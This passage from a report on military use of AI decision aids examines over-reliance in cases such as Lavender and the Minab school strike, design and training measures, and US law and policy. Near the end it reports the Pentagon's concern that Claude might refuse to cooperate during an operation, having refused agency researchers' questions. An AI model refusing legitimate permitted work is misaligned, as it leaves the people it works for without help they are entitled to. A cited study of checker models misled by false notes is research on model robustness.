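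On this account, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so the officers who reviewed the names were not necessarily mistaken about the tool. If that rate held for the full list, some 3,700 people were listed wrongly. Being on the list did not mean that a strike followed, so this figure is not a count of deaths.

Accounts conflict most sharply about human review. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Reviewers often confirmed only that the target was a man, which could catch some errors but could not show whether he was a fighter. Ten officers working 12 hours a day could have spent two minutes on each of the 37,000 names in a little over ten days, so the length of the list alone did not make such short reviews necessary.

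The Israeli military denied this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts may be partly true, since officers under pressure can reduce a required examination to seconds. Neither side has published records showing how long reviews took or how often reviewers rejected a name. The case strongly suggests that several officers regarded their review as a formality, but it is weak evidence of how the whole army worked.

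### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which adds that there has been no final count.

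Most of what is known about the targeting comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to reporters. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as a military facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws largely on Bloomberg's reporting, says satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the strike.

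In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Their age is probably only part of the explanation, because the visible changes date back almost a decade, according to Bloomberg, and pictures from 2019 may already have shown some of them.

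Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Five reviews offer much less protection when every reviewer relies on the same record. If each reviewer had a 30 percent chance of missing the error, and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss it in about one case in 400. But if they all accepted the same database entry, the chance could stay near 30 percent regardless of the number of reviewers.

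Two further checks might have been more independent. One is target vetting, an optional step in which staff confirm that the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. The other is a review by civilian-harm staff. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg, and did not look at the Minab site before the strike. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. If each review took 15 minutes, one person would need 250 hours to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need 25 hours each.

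### What part did AI play at Minab?

The Washington Post reported that Palantir's Maven system generated targets for the campaign, but public evidence does not establish that Maven proposed the school, that a language model handled the school's file, or that any AI system chose the target without people. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and it could have misled staff working entirely by hand.

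AI could still have contributed in two ways. Faster processing may have helped planners assemble such a long list so quickly, leaving less scrutiny for each target. Staff may also have relied on a check that the software did not perform. Bloomberg reported that some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound, this was an omission error. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its faults, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something else. According to Bloomberg, Palantir has since developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that this check had been missing, whoever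 was responsible for it.

*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that investigators found "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released the full findings by November 26, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much the over-reliance contributed.

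A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby compound. Outlook India's *UN Mission Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ To Believe US Forces Committed War Crimes* reports the mission's finding that US forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not adequately verify it. Planners could have believed both the old label and the newer intelligence, but the outdated database would then be only part of the explanation. The US State Department said it gave the mission's findings no credibility.

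The legal question is the same whether or not AI was involved. Amnesty International argues that relying on outdated intelligence would seriously violate the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

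Congress held a hearing on the wider problem on September 16, two days before CNN's report on the ship. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio (2026) reports their warning in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Minab fits that warning, since several groups of people approved the target. None of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon or a software company, so the hearing could not establish what Maven had shown its users.

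### Who could have stopped the error?

One way to tell an individual's over-reliance from a faulty procedure is to ask whether a more careful person in the same job could have acted differently. The answers below are judgments, and those for Lavender and Minab depend on disputed or incomplete accounts.

| Case | Was the machine's output wrong? | Could a more careful person have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
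| Chinese ship | Yes, according to CNN's sources | Yes, the analyst could have checked the answer |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Yes | Hardly, with a minute to decide and no wider air picture |
| Vincennes | Not the altitude data | Yes in principle, but under fire and with poor displays |
| Lavender | For about one name in ten, on the officers' account | Rarely, in reviews of 20 seconds |
| Minab | The database was wrong, and Maven's output is not public | Possibly, with current images or the 2019 note |

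The ship incident is the clearest case of individual over-reliance, but only the analyst over-relied on the chatbot. The commanders trusted what looked like a colleague's report and didn't know the claim came from AI. A lecture on automation bias would not have helped them unless someone had labeled the claim as AI-generated. Participants in the West Point experiment, by contrast, always knew when their advice came from an algorithm.

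Much of the over-reliance on Patriot, and on Lavender if the officers' account is right, was built into procedure. The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, and Israeli commanders had reportedly accepted an error rate before any reviewer saw a name, so replacing the crews or reviewers would have changed little. The Vincennes crew made a different mistake. They believed their own misreading over accurate data, so telling them to trust machines less would not have prevented them from shooting down the airliner.

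A chatbot makes an error like the one about the ship more likely because it can merge sources of very different quality into one confidently worded paragraph, in any format the user requests. Before such tools existed, an analyst with a weak guess had to write the report himself and might have noticed while writing how little evidence he had.

A language model could also make an error like Minab's harder to notice. If it summarizes a target file without dating each entry, a label from ten years ago will look current. The model could instead help catch such errors if it had access to both databases and someone instructed it to look for contradictions. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

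On the Vincennes, a tool that correctly reported whether the aircraft was climbing might have prevented the disaster. But an officer convinced that he was under attack might have asked how fast the F-14 was descending, and an answer based on that premise would have made the mistake worse. Chatbots are less relevant to the Patriot case, in which the system misclassified a radar track. With a system like Lavender, a language model could add a persuasive paragraph to each name on the list, and a reviewer with 20 seconds per name would have time to read the paragraph but not to check it.

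## Which training and design measures keep trust in line with reliability?

A reviewer with 20 seconds for each name will miss errors that take longer to spot. Designers can make errors easier to see, and trainers can make people more likely to look for them. Both take time, and some of the obvious measures work poorly. Much of the evidence comes from simulated aids that gave short answers, so it may not apply to a language model that writes whole pages.

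### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think about a question before they can accept its answer. The strictest form makes them commit to their own answer first. An officer who has written "ford too deep for trucks" has a reason to look again when the tool rates the ford passable. If he sees the tool's answer first, he may never form a view of his own.

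*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of delaying a simulated aid's advice. The aid was right 75 percent of the time, and 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some decided first and could revise after seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. When the aid was wrong about the ingredient, these groups followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

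Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to the aid's wrong advice. On the questions the aid got wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people who used it with forcing and 8 percent for those who used it without forcing. Accuracy over all questions was almost the same with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent), probably because people also rejected more good advice.

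The benefit does not always appear. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people a commander most wants to slow down.

For language models, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested a milder version. 214 people reviewed five plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, three of which contained a planted error. After reading each draft, some had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if the most critical step failed, some did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed". No prompt significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the button, though naming an assumption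 did better than the what-if question. But a second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked naming assumptions to less accurate feedback than clicking the button. These conflicting results give designers no good reason to add either prompt.

Deciding first may also help with a language model, because a sycophantic model may repeat a view contained in the question. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests starting with a neutral prompt and recording the person's and the model's judgments separately before comparing them, but describes both ideas as untested. The measure suits single judgments and not long documents, since writing one line about the ford takes a minute, while writing a first summary of forty patrol reports would take the six hours that the tool was supposed to save.

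### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations and web links as additions to a chatbot's answers. In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, each shown with a language model's answer. Half of the model's answers were deliberately wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, and some with both.

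| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a right answer | Minutes spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 1.39 |
| All three | 76.9% | 79.9% | 1.44 |

Adding sources to the answers reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten percentage points. People spent about half a minute longer on wrong answers when sources were shown, but only 11 seconds longer on right ones. Even with sources, more than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answer, and only about 28 percent opened a link. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so an officer who knows the subject would probably accept fewer wrong answers.

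A link can also raise trust even when nobody opens it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate the answers. People trusted answers more when they carried citations, even if the software had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. They checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. A staff tool should therefore probably print the relevant lines of the patrol report beside each sentence of the summary, so that staff can check it at a glance.

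Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because they left people satisfied. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65 percent of people had a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28 percent if they also saw an explanation. People were more accurate when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half.

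Older experiments explain the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The aid's explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested, which ran through a wall when the aid was wrong. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which take a long time to solve. It made no difference in small mazes, because people could solve them about as quickly as they could check the path. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help either, because following them took a lot of effort.

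An explanation helps when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody in that group followed wrong advice, although the group had only 15 people. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A route drawn on a map with the weight limit of each bridge is a useful explanation for the battalion, because an officer can see at once that a 30-ton vehicle is too heavy for a 20-ton bridge. A paragraph on why the route offers "the best balance of speed and security" gives him nothing to check. Another approach, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes to Miller, is to list the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. That would suit a choice between the road and the ford, although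 the staff would have more to read and would still have to decide.

### Stating confidence

Confidence figures should help a staff decide which of a language model's answers to check most carefully. They can do this only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 answers marked "80 percent" are right. The staff therefore has to test the figures on questions with known answers before using them.

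In *To Trust or to Think*, some people saw the simulated aid's confidence figure whenever it was low. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the explanation.

A trial with a language model had a better result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians on six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained a serious planted error. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average judgment of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The group saw the test accuracy and the case ratings together, so the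 trial can't show which one helped.

A traffic light takes a second or two to read, so it is one of the quickest measures to use, but it could mislead a staff. If all the models use the same three-week-old survey of the ford, they will probably agree and the light will be green, even if the ford has changed since the survey.

The wording of a prediction matters too. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. With the second wording, the commander knows where the number comes from and can ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble his own.

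### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is most useful if he sees the question and the source reports but not the tool's answer. Otherwise, both reviewers may accept the same mistake, as the people who reviewed the Minab target did when they relied on one database.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The AI was simulated, but the result suggests that showing senior officers a tool's answer and asking whether they agree is a weak form of review.

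Reviewing everything twice would use up much of the time saved, so a staff might have a second language model do the checking. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied models that checked computer code for security flaws using notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False assurances that a safeguard existed raised the share of real flaws the models missed by up to 19 percentage points. False reports that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and found it.

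Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance. These tests used code, but summaries of patrol reports can contain similar assurances, such as "the east bank is clear." If models treat intelligence the same way, a second model reviewing a summary is likely to accept that sentence. Staff should have the reviewing model check the sentence against the reports separately from the rest of the summary.

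### Practice with planted errors, and without the tool

In error-seeded training, an instructor plants mistakes in the tool's output without saying where, and afterwards shows the officers which ones they missed. Airports already do something similar by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then telling the screener that it was a test.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The experiment was small, so it is weak evidence on whether they also followed wrong advice less often, and the aid was not a language model.

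Practice helped the drone crews handle failed displays but not misunderstood messages. Training people to use a language model should therefore include the errors such models make, such as leaving out a minefield or stating an unconfirmed report as fact. Finding and discussing twenty planted errors takes an hour, at three minutes each. Instructors should keep planted errors out of live work, because one could end up in a real order.

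Exercises without the tool protect the knowledge that officers need to judge its output. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the results from the Polish endoscopists and Bainbridge's argument about unused skills. If the tool saves three hours per planning exercise and the staff does every fifth exercise by hand, the staff gives up an average of 36 minutes of that saving per exercise. Any estimate of how often the staff needs to work by hand is a guess.

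### Testing the officer and the tool together

Many evaluations rate only the software. *Trust but Verify* (2026), an Air University paper by Lieutenant Colonel Michael Perry, ranks language models for military use with weighted scores for qualities such as truthfulness and robustness. A buyer can use such a ranking to choose a model, but not to predict what a tired captain will do with its output.

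A joint test gives officers realistic work, such as the patrol reports from an old exercise, with the usual deadline and interruptions. The testers know the right answers and have planted some wrong ones. Language models can help write the material. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of breast imaging, used expert-reviewed synthetic patient cases. It argues that such cases let hospitals test clinicians and AI together before real use.

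Some officers also have to do the work without the tool, to provide a baseline for comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial designed to compare physicians who received error-free AI advice with those who received some wrong advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group averaged 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent. The newsletter attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups had AI. Without a group that had none, the trial can't show how much of the gap is harm from bad advice and how much is the benefit of good advice.

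Testers count how often officers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. In an invented example, a staff receives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The staff takes the test once with the ordinary tool and once with a version that makes officers give their own answer before seeing the recommendation.

| | Ordinary tool | Officers answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 68 | 56 |
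| Rejected right advice | 12 | 24 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 9 | 4 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 11 | 16 |
| Over-reliance rate (wrong advice accepted) | 9/20 = 45% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance rate (right advice rejected) | 12/80 = 15% | 24/80 = 30% |

The change prevents five commission errors but causes twelve needless rejections, so it is worth making only if a commission error does more than 2.4 times (12/5) as much harm as a needless rejection. That is easily true for questions about the ford but may not be for driving times. To avoid the problem with the West Point count, the testers should count a rejection only when the officer's first answer differed from the tool's.

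Twenty wrong recommendations are also too few for a precise result. If people accept 9 of the 20, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. A tool that errs once in a hundred answers would need 2,000 answers to produce 20 errors, so testers have to plant more errors than the tool would make. People may notice the extra errors and become more careful than usual, which would make the test understate over-reliance.

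A test result holds only for the version of the tool that the staff tested, in similar conditions. Because conditions keep changing, Probasco and colleagues recommend frequent or continuous certification of each unit that uses such a tool, with records of how well it performs. A new model, document store or region is a good reason to repeat the test. Nichols wants units to control the models they use, which would at least let them know when a model has changed. A hundred test items at three minutes each take an officer five hours, so a staff might use thirty after a minor update and the full set after a major one.

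Records of real use can supplement the test. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and the recommendation reached the final record in 67 of them. The model also helped clinicians remove all the risk in their original notes in 118 cases, so either count alone would give a misleading picture of the tool.

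### An intelligence summary with graded checks

Suppose the battalion's tool turns the forty patrol reports into a summary with thirty claims. The software marks every sentence that a model wrote, and the mark stays when someone copies the sentence into another document. The report on the Chinese ship, which commanders trusted, had no such mark. The intelligence officer traces each important claim to its source and checks it more thoroughly if an error would have worse consequences.

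| Claim | Written by | Source | If it is wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ford is passable for trucks | Model | Engineer survey, three weeks old | Trucks sink and the attack fails | A second officer reads all reports on the river, and a patrol measures the depth |
| One company holds the east bank | Model | Patrols 12 and 31, which disagree | The battalion attacks with too few troops | The officer reads both reports and notes the disagreement |
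| The road march takes 50 minutes | Model | Route software | A 20-minute delay | Spot check |
| The enemy reserve will stay in town | Officer | His own judgment | The enemy counterattacks at the ford | The staff war-games both possibilities |

Suppose 20 of the 30 claims are minor, seven are important and three are critical. The officer spot-checks four minor claims at two minutes each and opens the source of every important claim at four minutes each. Each critical claim takes 20 minutes, including the second officer's time. The checks take 96 minutes in total. None of them would find a minefield missing from the summary, so he spends another half hour searching the reports for mines, obstacles and the ford.

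The graded check takes 126 minutes, compared with three hours for checking everything. Adding the half hour of prompting and the average of 48 minutes for corrections from the earlier example brings the summary to 3.4 hours instead of six. The staff saves 2.6 hours, against 1.7 with a full check, if the graded check catches the same serious errors. The patrol to the ford takes extra time, but a careful staff would send one anyway.

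### Do checks destroy the speed advantage?

Checking a plan sometimes takes as long as writing one, and then the tool saves no time on that task. It still saves time on most staff work, because few claims need the time-consuming checks.

The earlier rule for when to check assumed that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share *q*, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*) × *q* × *L* > *C*

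where *r* is again the tool's accuracy, *L* the loss from a missed error and *C* the time to check. Suppose the tool is right 95 percent of the time, and a ten-minute check catches 80 percent of its errors. The check pays off when an error would cost more than 10 / (0.05 × 0.8), or 250 minutes. A 20-minute delay on the road falls well below that, and the 600 minutes lost at the ford are well above it.

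A careful check is most useful just before the last step that staff can easily undo, because errors do little harm while someone can still reverse them. If an AI tool leaves a name out of the meeting notes, a colleague adds it the next day. A wrong packing list means a second trip if the depot is nearby, but in the field the unit goes without the missing items. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building, and targeting also carries legal duties that apply however little time there is. An error can also become harder to reverse as it spreads. A chatbot's guess about a ship's cargo is harmless on the analyst's screen but hard to recall once other headquarters have it as an intelligence report.

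Some decisions leave no time to read the sources or call a second reviewer, such as when a crew has a minute to respond to an incoming missile. The checking then has to happen beforehand, through tests and limits on what the system may recommend. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders authorize a tool for particular conditions and withdraw it when those conditions change, much as they already raise and lower the authority to use weapons.

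### Are purpose-built tools safer than general chatbots?

A narrow tool is easier to test than a general chatbot. Probasco and colleagues cite software that calculates what an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. Testers can compare its answers with the actual view, and users can ask it little else. The researchers expect users to try general chatbots on tasks that nobody has tested. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators.

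However, a tool made for the military isn't necessarily narrow. Scale AI markets Donovan as a chatbot that customers can adapt to classified data, but the version in the War College game ran on a general model, GPT-4o. Schroder and colleagues' battalion planner also misread data despite extra training on military documents.

Vendors that say specialized products are safer also sell them, so a buyer should ask for test results comparing how well its own staff do their tasks with the product and with a general chatbot. The specialized product might well do better if it refuses questions outside its tested range, shows which lines of a report support each claim and gives the date of each source. A vendor could add the same features to a general model. If a product differs from a public chatbot only in its military name and secure server, users need to check its answers just as carefully.

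## What do military rules require of those who field and use these tools?

A staff can choose to adopt all these checks, but few rules require it to. The strictest rules govern attacks, whatever software the staff used to plan them. Most rules about AI itself are either department policy, which officials can change or waive, or political promises that no court enforces.

### The duty to verify a target

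Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

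The law allows commanders to rely on advice. They have always acted on reports they could not check in person, and their legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available at the time. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Suppose the battalion's tool marks a house near the bridge as an enemy command post. With a day and a half to plan, the staff can easily open the two patrol reports behind the label, so the commander has a weak defense if no one does so before the attack. If mortar fire is coming from the house, much less checking may be feasible.

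A tool that helps an army meet the legal standard can also raise that standard. If software can compare a target file with a second database in seconds, a staff will find it hard to justify skipping the comparison. The standard is harder to apply when an army sets its own pace. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each name may be doing everything feasible in that time, but his commanders could have given him longer by attacking fewer people, so the deadline they chose is a poor excuse for not checking.

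Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a school or house is civilian when in doubt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, similarly requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither sets a percentage at which doubt ends, so a tool's confidence score of 73 percent cannot settle whether doubt remains. A commander who orders an unlawful attack because he honestly believed bad advice has usually not committed a war crime, because most such crimes require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. His state may still be responsible for the attack.

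### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The best-known American policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of AI advice, ran the Pentagon office that handled the directive's 2023 revision. He told reporters at the time that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

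The directive covers some advisory functions, although critics sometimes claim that it leaves out systems that only advise people. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank the ones he has selected, provided that the operator decides what to engage. For these systems, the directive requires realistic testing, a display that trained operators can readily understand, and certified training. It does not cover chatbots, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

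| Use | How the directive treats it | Testing and training under the directive | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot drafts courses of action | Not a weapon system | Not required | Not required |
| A missile launcher's own software points out targets | Semi-autonomous weapon | Required | Not required |
| Separate intelligence software lists the same targets | Depends on what counts as part of the weapon system | Uncertain | Not required |
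| A weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | Autonomous weapon | Required | Required, except for some defensive and non-lethal systems |

Maven is closest to the third row. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes the equipment a weapon needs to operate. Officials could read that definition as including or excluding targeting software, and excluding it means less work for the people running the program.

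President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and ordered a review every year after that. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by late November. A 2023 law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers could learn of a revision before the public does.

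Chatbots fall under the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. Under one of these, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within those uses. A general-purpose chatbot fits this principle badly. A 2021 memo added six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results, published on October 14. Most teams had taken at least initial steps, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are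 too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. A clearer problem is that the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 positions by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are ultimately a memo.

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's second name since 2025, covers AI used for advice as well as AI used in weapons. One of its seven lead projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support. Another, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million personnel access to commercial models at all classification levels. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

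He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wants to eliminate include those in testing, evaluation and certification. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive the directive's testing rules, although the public memo does not mention it.

Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that speed "defines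 victory in the AI era". The memo adds that models are becoming more robust every day, so the department cannot work with old ones.

The argument about old models has some merit, since newer models are better at flagging when a document lacks the answer. The claim about risk is much weaker, because Hegseth offers no evidence for it and applies it equally to a supply report and a target list.

Critics object that haste removes the main evidence a commander has for trusting a tool. In May 2025, Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to about half its size. Each new model also requires a new test of officers working with the tool. A short test fits within thirty days, but repeating it is a burden. Suppose a staff uses three chatbots and each gets a new version every two months. If a full test takes five hours, each officer would spend 90 hours a year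 on testing. A 30-item test would reduce that to 27 hours but would miss more problems.

The strategy's incentives also favor heavy use. Hegseth ordered measurements of deployment speed, usage and mission effect, and wants funding to depend mainly on the last two. He did not ask for a count of how often staffs accept wrong answers, and a tool that officers follow blindly will have high usage. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" face a review of their funding, so a commander who wants his staff to practice without the tool may have to defend the exercise to budget officials.

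Trump's June memorandum partly takes the opposite approach. It requires testing of AI systems across the national security agencies and calls for standard test methods and a training curriculum by early October. Personnel are to learn AI's capabilities and limits, which is the closest the memorandum comes to addressing over-reliance. It also forbids vendors to change a model materially without the government's knowledge and approval, which could at least help staffs know when to retest. But it rescinds a 2024 memorandum and the guidance issued under it, which had required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and train its operators. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

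Congress has set one requirement that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders a team led by the Pentagon's digital and AI office to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing the department's AI models. Until then, most staff tools can enter service without being assessed under it. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that this provision was not yet final in October, and that Hegseth began preparing a similar command himself in a September 30 memo. Both commands concern uncrewed forces, not the advice that staffs receive.

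The most useful recent model for a rule on AI advice is a Pentagon instruction on software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction, in force since September 8, treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-written change that affects security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. The instruction does not cover intelligence reports. If a similar rule had applied to the report on the Chinese ship, someone would have had to check the claim about the cargo before the report went out, and commanders could have seen that a model was involved.

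### Who sets the limits on use?

Hegseth's strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a vendor's models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, centered on this policy. Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company argued current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. It did not ask for an exception for planning or intelligence analysis, for which agencies reportedly already used Claude.

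After talks broke down, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on March 3, 2026. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

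Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court read the second statute as not requiring bad intent. The judges accepted the Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

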